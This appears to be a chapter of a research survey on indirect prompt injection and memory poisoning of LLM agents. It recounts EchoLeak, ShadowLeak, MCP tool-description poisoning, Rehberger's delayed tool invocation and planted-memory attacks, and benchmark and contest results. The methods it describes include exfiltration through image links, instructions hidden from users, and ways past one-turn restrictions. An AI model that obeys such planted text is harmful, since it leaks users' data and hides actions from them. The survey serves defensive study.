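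The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%. The detailed results show that this figure measures retrieval. In 81.2% of tests, every retrieved record was poisoned. The attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6% of tests, and even that figure may be too high. In one set-up of the health-records agent, running on the open model Llama 3, every search returned only poisoned records and the agent took the attacker's action 21.5% of the time, but 65.6% of runs were counted as reaching the final effect. That agent got only 37.7% of its tasks right without an attack, so some of the runs counted as successful attacks may have been ordinary mistakes.

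An attacker targeting the office assistant would also need the employee to use the phrase, which might reach her in a template or a form that she copies from. Optimising the phrase requires access to an encoder, although phrases optimised on one encoder generally worked on others, including one of OpenAI's that outsiders can use but not inspect. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the store, and did not study how to get an agent to save a poisoned record in its own memory.

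### EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product much like the office assistant, answers employees' questions from their company's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak confidential data, and they reported the flaw, now known as EchoLeak, to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*.

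The attacker sends an employee an email worded like a business message to a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the employee later asks Copilot about a confidential matter, Copilot's search brings the email into the context along with internal documents. Copilot follows the planted instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, and the request carries the details to the attacker. The attack also evaded a filter on outside links and a rule that limited which sites images could come from.

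The employee had to ask Copilot a question, but she never clicked on anything. Copilot couldn't send email, and forbidding it to do so wouldn't have helped, because any automatic request to an outside server can carry data out.

Copilot might not have read the EchoLeak email for weeks, but the email took effect in the first answer after retrieval. EchoLeak is therefore an immediate attack, counting from when the text enters the context. It would still have been hard to trace, because the planted text included an instruction not to mention the email.

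Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

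A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer and company network might have had no record of the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no sign of a campaign against the public.

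### How often attempts fail

EchoLeak was the work of specialists who got past several defences in turn, and most injection attempts fail. Damianakis and Psounis calculated a 2% success rate from two public contests, one of which was LLMail-Inject, where entrants wrote emails meant to hijack an LLM email assistant. The rate for email alone could be higher or lower.

If each email had an independent 2% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sent 100 different ones would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, because a hundred variations on a bad idea may all fail for the same reason. Contestants could also adjust their emails after seeing earlier results, while an attacker who writes to a stranger's assistant may learn nothing from a failure. On the other hand, Damianakis and Psounis found that LLMail-Inject's contestants favoured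 kinds of attack that the usual benchmarks seldom include, so a good benchmark score may not mean that a system can resist such attackers.

### Injections on the open web

The largest published count of injections on web pages comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, about half of that month's Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then removed articles and tutorials that only discussed injections. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million, from only 285 hosts.

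Website operators had put 81% of these injections on their own sites. The researchers added more cases from two services that scan internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387, and sorted them by purpose, sometimes giving one injection several labels. The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt the AI system reading them, for example by making it output random numbers. Another 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tried to make bots reveal themselves. About 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. Only 13 tried to extract data, and nine of those asked only for the system prompt.

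Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that had to summarise the pages. The models followed the injections 3.9% of the time when a program had stripped the page down to plain text (8% for the small models), and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its HTML code. Most of the injections were invisible to human readers, and the HTML contains signs of this, such as a tag that hides a passage. Plain text removes those signs, so the hidden command looks like any other sentence. Part of the difference, however, comes from failed runs. About a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model's context.

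The models in this test had no tools, so the percentages can't be applied directly to agents. The count is also a minimum, because a search for English trigger phrases misses other languages and unusual wording. It would also miss pages built like PoisonedRAG's passages, which contain only a false claim, and the number of such pages is unknown.

Google searched Common Crawl too and found that most matches were educational material about prompt injection. Its researchers reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google did not publish how common injections were at the start, so the rise could be from a very small number. SecurityWeek quotes the Google researchers as saying that the attacks showed little sophistication. Some injections tried to make an AI delete the files on a user's machine, which the researchers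 thought unlikely to work. They also saw few of the advanced methods for stealing data that security researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, though neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

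By mid-2026 there was clearer evidence of criminal intent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers manipulated search engines to rank their sites higher, the web equivalent of meeting the retrieval condition, and hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key. The other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and instructed agents to treat it as the genuine site.

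Zscaler tested its own agent on both sites with 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake DeBank as legitimate, but no model did so once it had the real site for comparison. This fits the results in PoisonedRAG, where attacks succeeded less often as more clean text reached the model.

In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were advertising subscriptions to indirect-injection tools on closed forums (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). The advertisements are evidence that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that the tools work.

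## Manipulated tool outputs and tool descriptions, from 2024

In 2023 most applications let a language model do little more than search and write, so an injection usually resulted in a bad answer. Greshake and colleagues made a mock assistant send email on an attacker's instructions but did not measure how often such attacks worked. By 2024 developers were connecting models to dozens of tools, and researchers began measuring how often text in a tool's result led to a harmful action.

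Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a pattern that the security researcher Johann calls the "AI Kill Chain". An injection turns the agent into a confused deputy, and the agent then calls a tool without anyone's approval. Many agents ask the user to confirm any action that isn't on a list of permitted ones. Several of the exploits Willison collected used a permitted action, writing to a file, to change the agent's settings and add more dangerous tools to that list.

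The assistant also uses each tool result to decide what to do next. If an attacker has changed the auditors' address in a contact directory, the assistant copies the false address into the mail tool and sends the report to the attacker, even though no instruction was planted.

An attacker can get at a tool's text in three places.

| Entry point | Who can write there | When the model reads it | Example |
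|---|---|---|---|
| The data a tool returns | Anyone who can write to something the tool reads | After the agent calls the tool | The notes in a calendar invitation contain an order to mail the report |
| The tool's description | Whoever runs the tool | Before the model chooses a tool | A currency converter's description contains the same order |
| A description changed after approval | Whoever runs the tool | The next time the program loads the list of tools | The converter was harmless when the employee approved it |

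A tool's description is in the agent's context from the start, even if the agent never uses the tool, whereas data planted in a tool's results has no effect until the agent calls that tool. Wen and colleagues found that attack text in tool results worked far more often when it arrived early in a run. If the same holds for descriptions, being in the context from the start makes a malicious description more likely to work.

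### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two benchmarks from 2024 established the usual way to measure attacks through returned data. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) contains 1,054 test cases, which combine 17 tools that a user might need with 62 that an attacker might want the agent to call. In each case, the user makes an ordinary request, and the tool's result contains an instruction to harm the user or steal private data. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the instruction 24% of the time. The rate nearly doubled when a standard demand for obedience preceded the instruction.

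InjecAgent's tools returned prepared text, whereas the tools in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the suite that Wen and colleagues later used, let an agent's actions change the simulation. *AgentDojo* pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. After each run, a program inspects the simulation to check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The standard attack text worked on GPT-4o about half the time.

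Both sets of scores are now out of date, and so is some of the design. Neither benchmark covers coding agents or agents that operate a screen, and neither checks whether the user could have noticed the attack. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a bigger problem is that early benchmarks came with a small set of handwritten attacks, and most published success rates still come from a fixed set. Real attackers revise their text when it fails, and adaptive attacks of this kind have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong against fixed ones.

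A newer benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), tested 19 models and found that attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the outcome, and in 15.4% when fixed rules did. Based on the language model's judgments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview had the highest rate, at 41.9%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was 8.4%. Several of the models are small or old, so the average is a poor guide to how vulnerable the best agents are.

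The Haiku result also shows harm that attack success rates don't measure. Haiku completed 75.0% of the users' tasks without an attack and 52.6% with one, a drop of 22.4 points. The attacker succeeded in only 8.4% of runs, so the attacks apparently ruined many tasks without achieving the attacker's goal.

### Instructions in a tool's description

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools that run on other people's servers. Each server supplies a list of tools with descriptions, the model picks a tool, and the agent's program sends the call to the server and puts the result into the model's context.

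A tool's description explains when and how to use the tool, so the model can't simply ignore instructions in it. But whoever built the tool also wrote the description. In a tool-poisoning attack, the attacker hides malicious instructions in the description or other metadata, as *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) explains.

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a tool description in April 2025. The tool appeared to add two numbers, but its description contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer, including a login key, and to pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. The coding program Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but displayed it in a shortened form that hid the stolen data.

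In a second demonstration that month, a tool's description was harmless when the user approved it but later became malicious. The new description made the agent send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool. The malicious tool didn't need access to WhatsApp itself, so checking which tools can reach sensitive data would have missed it.

### Descriptions that change after approval

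Tool descriptions change too often for a company to defend itself by reviewing every change. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked the 2,517 connectors available in the two products. A connector links the assistant to an outside service and may offer many tools. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, 931 of the connectors changed in ways that affected their capabilities, permissions or instructions.

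| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions to the context | 283 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to write or delete | 21 |

Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24 in this period, and the number with write access rose from 3 to 10. Users rarely got a notification or a new consent request when a connector changed.

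PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for this kind of change, did not report that any of these changes was malicious. Most were presumably ordinary product updates, which makes an attack harder to spot because a reviewer would have to find one malicious rewrite among more than a thousand.

An honest vendor's instructions can also lead an agent to send data in ways the user didn't expect. The connector for a service called Aleph includes an instruction to submit feedback whenever a tool returns wrong or incomplete results. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work. The instruction arrived through a new ChatGPT field that lets a connector add text directly to the model's context. The number of connectors using the field rose from zero in early May to 283 by the end of June.

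### Waiting for the user or acting at once

ChatGPT apps are third-party programs that run inside a ChatGPT conversation using MCP. OpenAI's store had 888 of them by May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share one context, so a user can ask ChatGPT to plan a trip using both a flight app and a calendar app. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) tested whether one app could use that shared context to misdirect another.

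The researchers wrote a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and an innocent one that finds hotels. When the user asks about viewpoints in Tokyo, the malicious app returns a genuine list but also plants an instruction through a standard feature that lets apps send follow-up messages to the model. The researchers compared two kinds of instruction.

A conditional injection changes what the model does with a later request. In the paper's example, the planted text makes ChatGPT search for hotels in Osaka when the user asks for a hotel. The hotel app works properly and returns hotels in Osaka. If the user notices, she will probably blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT made a mistake.

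In an imperative injection, the attacker instructs the model to call the other app's tool immediately, with inputs the attacker has chosen, even though the user hasn't asked for a hotel.

Wang and colleagues found a trade-off between stealth and impact. A conditional injection is harder to notice because the user expects the action, but the attacker has to wait for the user to request it. An imperative injection can do harm immediately, especially with tools that book or send something, but the user may notice the attack because they didn't request the action. The researchers also consider conditional injections more reliable, since the model is already about to call a tool when the instruction takes effect.

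Both kinds of attack worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, from o3 to GPT 5.5 Thinking, although one model needed different wording. The published results show only whether an attack succeeded on each model, not how often, so the claim about reliability rests mostly on the argument about timing.

In the office assistant example, the contrast matters most when the employee must approve outgoing mail. There is a good chance she will refuse if the assistant asks to send a report she never mentioned. But she may well approve if she has just asked it to mail the report and only the address is wrong. The first attack is immediate, and the second is delayed within a session.

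Wang and colleagues also compared several ways for an app to get text into the context of GPT 5.5 Thinking. Instructions in a tool's description influenced the model's behaviour. Instructions in the structured data a tool returned also reached the model, but it resisted every version they tried. ChatGPT trusts tool descriptions about as much as text from a developer, which may explain the difference. If so, training a model to distrust tool results will not protect it from a malicious description.

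The follow-up feature also had two undocumented options. One gave an app's message the priority of a system message, and the other hid the message from the user. The researchers analysed 806 app bundles and found none that used either option. They reported the problem to OpenAI in March 2026, and OpenAI classified it as outside its bug bounty programme, which treats prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour. The options were still available in May.

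The apps in the experiment never went through OpenAI's store review. A review might have stopped the malicious one, but an app can fetch its follow-up text from its own server after approval.

### Public contests

Contests resemble real attacks more closely than fixed tests do, because contestants can change their approach when it fails. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with 22 models from eight developers. Contestants could attack through the chat or through outside data. Claude models were the most robust overall. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated its failure rate, possibly because contestants already had attacks that worked on other models.

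Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later contest devoted to indirect injection. It offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a screen. In one, the attacker had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

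Contestants successfully attacked every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the scenarios and on several model families. The number of successful attacks kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants didn't run out of attacks that worked.

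The success rates could overstate or understate the agents' vulnerability. Contestants saw the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, which a stranger emailing an office assistant would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. On the other hand, most of the models ran without their extended reasoning, and attackers had only one turn, so they could not lead an agent through a chain of harmless-looking tool calls.

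The contest platform judged only the 67,634 attempts that contestants submitted. Of those, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submitted attempts but 3.2% of all attempts. As with HackAPrompt, the success rate for a single try is probably nearer the lower figure.

The contest has become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes in which people attack agents as companies ship them, including the program around the model. This tests a product better than attacking the model in a prepared conversation, because the program may block an action that the model attempts.

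### Published rates by surface and number of attempts

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which arrive in the user's message, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The failure rates were therefore about 0.01% and 2.87%. If the tests were comparable with those of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, OpenAI cut direct failures by about four fifths in two months but indirect failures by only about a quarter.

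The shared contest compares Anthropic's and Google's models under the same rules, though the models it ranked now have successors. PromptArmor's benchmark *FrontierBreach* is more recent and tests long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which suggests that the model is unusually hard to attack but not immune.

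Attacks also succeed more often with more attempts. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), researchers gave a small open model text to summarise that contained an instruction to call a tool. The model called the tool at least once in 86.1% of cases after three attempts with different texts, and in 99.6% after ten. Sending the same text ten times worked in 93.6% of cases. A warning in the prompt made little difference by the tenth attempt.

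That model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and a modern commercial model would fail far less often. The result is still useful because different attempts on the model were close to independent, as the 87% estimate for a hundred different emails assumed.

Some newer tests include repeated attempts in the score. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it, tries up to 18 different attacks on a case and counts the case as broken if at least one succeeds. *AutoPI* likewise reports success for a stated number of attempts. Another approach is to change one feature of an attack at a time and adapt the attack to each model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents this method from an October study of 14 models.

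The published figures answer quite different questions.

| Test | Where the attack entered | What the figure counts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (Cross) | User's message | Failures in OpenAI's tests | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol (Cross) | Outside content | Failures in OpenAI's tests | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Dziemian and colleagues) | Tool results, files and web pages | All contest attempts | 0.5% |
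| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Dziemian and colleagues) | Tool results, files and web pages | All contest attempts | 8.5% |
| 19 models (*INFUSE*) | Outside content | Attacked runs | 19.6% |
| Small open model (*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*) | Text to summarise | At least one success in ten attempts | 99.6% |

The table does not show that Claude Opus 4.5 is safer than GPT-6 Sol. The contest's attackers were often experimenting, and their attacks usually had to stay hidden from the user to count, but OpenAI may have used only attacks it already knew to be strong.

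### Attacks on shipped agents in summer 2026

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) recounts how four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One, PromptArmor's study of changing connectors, measured an exposure and did not break into anything. Two others covered slower attacks, one using a false memory planted by email and the other using tampered model weights.

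The fourth concerned Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read pages and click on things for the user. The security company Manifold found that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a click was real, so a hostile extension could fake one with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking.

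Constantin sees the same flaw behind all four pieces of research. But in the Chrome case, unlike in most injections, the attacker didn't have to manipulate the model, because the extension's ordinary code treated the fake click as the user's. Engineers can add a check for real clicks without training the model to distinguish instructions from data.

The security company Zenity, by contrast, attacked browser agents through content they read. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that emails and posts on X could hijack Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Zenity demonstrated account takeovers, phishing and unauthorised purchases on Amazon. It had reported the attacks to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026, but neither had fixed them when the details became public.

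## Dormant triggers in memory and model weights, from 2024

Benchmarks such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo put attack text in front of an agent, let it finish the user's task, and then checked whether it had done what the attacker wanted. If it hadn't, they counted the attack as a failure. This test can miss a dormant trigger, whose payload is designed to do nothing until some condition occurs, such as a word from the user, a topic or a certain kind of task.

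Suppose the office assistant reads an attacker's email on Monday and saves a note to copy an outside address on every confidential report. The note has no effect until three weeks later, when the employee asks the assistant to mail a confidential report to her manager and it copies in the attacker. By then the email is no longer in the context, and there is nothing wrong with her request.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, define this pattern formally. Let $h_t$ be everything that happens while the agent handles the user's request number $t$, and $s_t$ whatever it has kept from earlier requests. After each request the agent updates what it keeps by some rule $f$:

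$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, h_t)$$

Let $U(h)$ be 1 if the attacker's objective comes about during a request and 0 if not. If the attacker's text arrives during request $t$ and takes effect $k$ requests later, then

$$U(h_t) = 0, \qquad U(h_{t+k}) = 1$$

A monitor that checks each request separately will find the attack text in the first request but the harm only in the second, which contains no new attack text.

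AgentPoison's planted records also stayed dormant until a trigger appeared, but the attacker could write directly to the agent's store. The newer work examines whether an outsider can plant the payload through an ordinary email or web page.

### Waiting for the user's next message

Johann Rehberger, who also described the "AI Kill Chain", found a simple version in Google's Gemini in November 2023. Gemini had extensions for looking up flights and hotels, and another for accessing the user's email and documents. To guard against injection, Google prevented Gemini from calling the email and documents extension in the same conversation turn in which it read untrusted content.

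*Google Gemini*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains how he got around this restriction. He planted an instruction in an email that told Gemini to search the user's documents at the next request. When the user asked about the email, Gemini did not search the documents. When she sent another message, Gemini opened a document and printed its text. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. It works because the restriction lasted for only one turn, while the email stayed in the context for the rest of the conversation. The conditional injections that Wang and colleagues planted through ChatGPT apps rely on the same delay.

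The harm was limited because Gemini showed the document only to its owner and Google had already closed one route for sending data out. Rehberger later used the delay to change Gemini's long-term memory, which Gemini also would not normally do while handling untrusted content. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, he uploads a document about Einstein and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end the summary with an offer to say more and a condition that it save certain facts if the user says "yes". When he says yes, Gemini records that he is 102 years old and thinks the earth is flat.

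Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. Gemini displayed a notice whenever it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the attack. Nassi, Cohen and Yair, who also studied attacks on Gemini, describe poisoning the current session as the step that leads to permanently poisoning Gemini's memory.

### Memories planted by strangers and by other users

OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September. That month, Rehberger published an attack on the macOS app that used the memory as spyware, as The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to look at a web link that hosted a malicious image. From then on, the app sent all of the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers to Rehberger's server. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's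 Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* confirms that this continued in new chats.

This was Rehberger's second report to OpenAI about ChatGPT's memory. According to Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), he had shown a month earlier that he could plant false memories, and the second report added a working demonstration of data theft. OpenAI fixed the macOS app. Any message triggered the payload, so it was hardly dormant, but it outlasted the conversation in which the victim opened the link.

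In MINJA, an attack Dong and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker is another user of the same agent. Some agents save past requests and their own answers in a shared store and use them as examples. As Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojan Hippo*, the attacker only sends queries, and the agent's own outputs become the poisoned records. The queries contain hints that lead the agent to write down a false reasoning step, for example that one patient's data is now filed under another patient's number. The attacker repeats the query with shorter and shorter hints until the agent stores the false step next to a normal-looking question. When someone else asks a similar question, the agent retrieves the record and copies the reasoning.

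MINJA would threaten the office assistant only if employees shared one memory and the attacker was among them. Piet and colleagues consider this scenario less realistic than one in which a trusted user's agent reads a stranger's email.

### Written, retrieved and acted on

A planted memory does harm only if the agent writes it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step in *Hidden in Memory*. Their attacker controls one document that the user shares with an assistant, and can't see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations.

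The researchers combined ordinary documents, such as news articles, patents and code, with false memories to make 700 test cases. In 500 of them, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it was about how an agent should act, for example that the user wants all exported files uploaded to a certain server. The researchers used one language model to draft the hidden text and another to explain why drafts had failed, until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories.

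When the model selected what to save, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false preferences and 91.5% of the false instructions about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the preferences and 6.5% of the instructions. A cruder attack, which put the false memory in a fake customer review, worked less than 5% of the time on the GPT models, but it planted 62% to 79% of the false preferences on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

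The chance that the whole attack succeeds is a product of three rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(W) \times P(R \mid W) \times P(A \mid W, R)$$

Here $W$ means that the agent wrote the memory, $R$ that it later retrieved the memory, and $A$ that it acted on it. Each rate is calculated only from cases that passed the previous step, so the rates can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. The table gives the results for false instructions about actions when the later task was related to the memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

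| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |

For GPT-5.5 the calculation is 0.790 × 0.987 × 0.833 = 0.650. Out of 100 attempts, the agent wrote 79 false memories, retrieved 78 of them and acted on 65. These figures come from one fixed attack text, so the first column differs somewhat from the rates above. Claude's two rates of 100% are based on only three memories. Its resistance came almost entirely from not writing the false memories. When the researchers planted the memories themselves, Claude acted on them in 60% of related tasks.

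That 60% is the low end of the paper's best-known result, that poisoned memories cause harmful actions in 60 to 89% of cases. What counts as a case varies between versions of the paper. In the full paper's abstract, the range is a share of successful retrievals, but in the *Hidden in Memory* abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, it is a share of successful injections. The introduction presents the same range as a retrieval rate.

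The definitions and detailed results support the full paper's abstract. The figure measures how often the agent acted on a false memory once it was in context, and it covers only related tasks. Including sessions where the memory wasn't retrieved would barely change it, because the agent retrieved at least 94% of the planted memories on those tasks. On unrelated tasks, the agent retrieved 13 to 18% of them and acted on a retrieved memory 6 to 17% of the time.

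The way a system searches its memory can also make the attack more likely to succeed. Some systems always load the few memories closest to the request, however poor the match. This kind of search retrieved the false instructions in at least 98% of unrelated tasks, because requests to an agent tend to resemble instructions to an agent. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that the whole attack would then succeed in up to 27.5% of unrelated tasks on the most vulnerable model, instead of at most 5%.

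Attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude also planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on each. These tests used only attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

### A hundred harmless sessions

Piet and colleagues tested an attack almost identical to the running example. Their simulated assistant can read, search and send email, and the attacker sends it a single message. When the user asks the assistant to go through her inbox, it stores the instructions hidden in that message. They take effect only when she mentions her finances, health, taxes, legal affairs or identity documents. The assistant then emails what she wrote to the attacker.

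The study compared four kinds of memory: a list that the assistant edits itself, a set of facts that a second model extracts from each conversation, a searchable archive of past conversations, and a long context that keeps the conversations themselves. For each topic and type of memory, a program rewrote the attacker's email until it worked on a practice case, then tested that version on four new cases. The user had 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive topic.

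| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails written for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| List edited by the assistant | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Extracted facts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable archive | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Long context | 100% | 60% | 35% |

Each percentage comes from about 20 cases (five topics with four cases each), so differences of five or ten points mean little. On Gemini, success did not steadily decline as the number of harmless sessions rose from zero to 100, but the order of those sessions mattered. When the researchers shuffled them 20 times for the long context, the attack succeeded on every case in 14 runs and much less often in the other six.

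The attacker in these tests also knew the assistant's system prompt and its type of memory. A stranger would not know these, but could set up a copy of a public product and practise on it. The figures are best read as what a well-prepared attacker could achieve.

Piet and colleagues suggest that stored payloads work so well partly because many assistants load memories into the system prompt at the start of a session. Models learn in training to trust the system prompt more than tool results, so content that arrived in an untrusted email later returns as trusted text.

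### Hidden instructions and false facts

Li and colleagues ran the same 474 cases in four versions, for a total of 1,896 test instances, to compare the effects of where a payload is hidden. In one version, the attack had to work immediately. In the other three, the payload stayed dormant in the session's context, in memory, or in a skill, which is a stored set of instructions for a certain kind of task.

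The tests used three kinds of payload. The first is an instruction to do something harmful later. The second is an instruction that needs information the attacker doesn't have, so the agent must first get it from the user. In one case, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. The agent asked for the name of a private code repository and gave an outsider access to it, then listed the coffee shops. The third is a false fact with no instruction in it. The table gives success rates averaged over seven models.

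| Payload | At once | From the session | From memory | From a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction that needs the user's information | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The paper's overall averages understate the delayed attacks because they include the immediate ones. For hidden instructions, the overall average is 26.8%, but the three delayed versions alone average 32.9%. For false facts, the overall average is 45.6%, and the delayed versions alone average 56.1%.

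Planted false facts worked best in every location. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product, and it deleted a different one because the attacker had changed the saved product number. The office assistant would make the same kind of mistake if an attacker changed the auditors' address in its notes. As with PoisonedRAG, there is no command for a filter to detect, and the user did ask for the action.

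A model's resistance to immediate attacks did not reliably predict its resistance to delayed ones. GPT-5.4 carried out 3.7% of the hidden instructions immediately and none from the session, but 35.2% from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 6.2% immediately and 92.6% from a skill.

When the instructions were hidden, the agents wrote to memory in 84.1% of runs but carried out the attack in only 32.4%, so about half the runs left a payload in memory that had not yet caused harm. The researchers then gave two of the models another harmless request in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the share of stored instructions that had taken effect from 41.0% to 85.6%, with no further action by the attacker.

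The success rate for false facts in the session's context fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the trigger appeared up to 20 requests later. For skills, it fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%.

In all these tests, a language model simulated the tools, and the attack texts followed fixed templates. Li and colleagues repeated a smaller set of the tests in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working files and databases. The attacks succeeded about 40% of the time on both models tested.

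### The design of the memory

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) mainly varies the memory system. The benchmark links AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 task sessions. In the standard setting, the attacker adds a payload to one tool result in the first session and does nothing more. Five open-source memory systems each store what happens differently, and an optimiser adapts the payload to each system.

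The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one field, such as banking or travel, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

| Memory system | Payload stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti (graph of relations) | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% |
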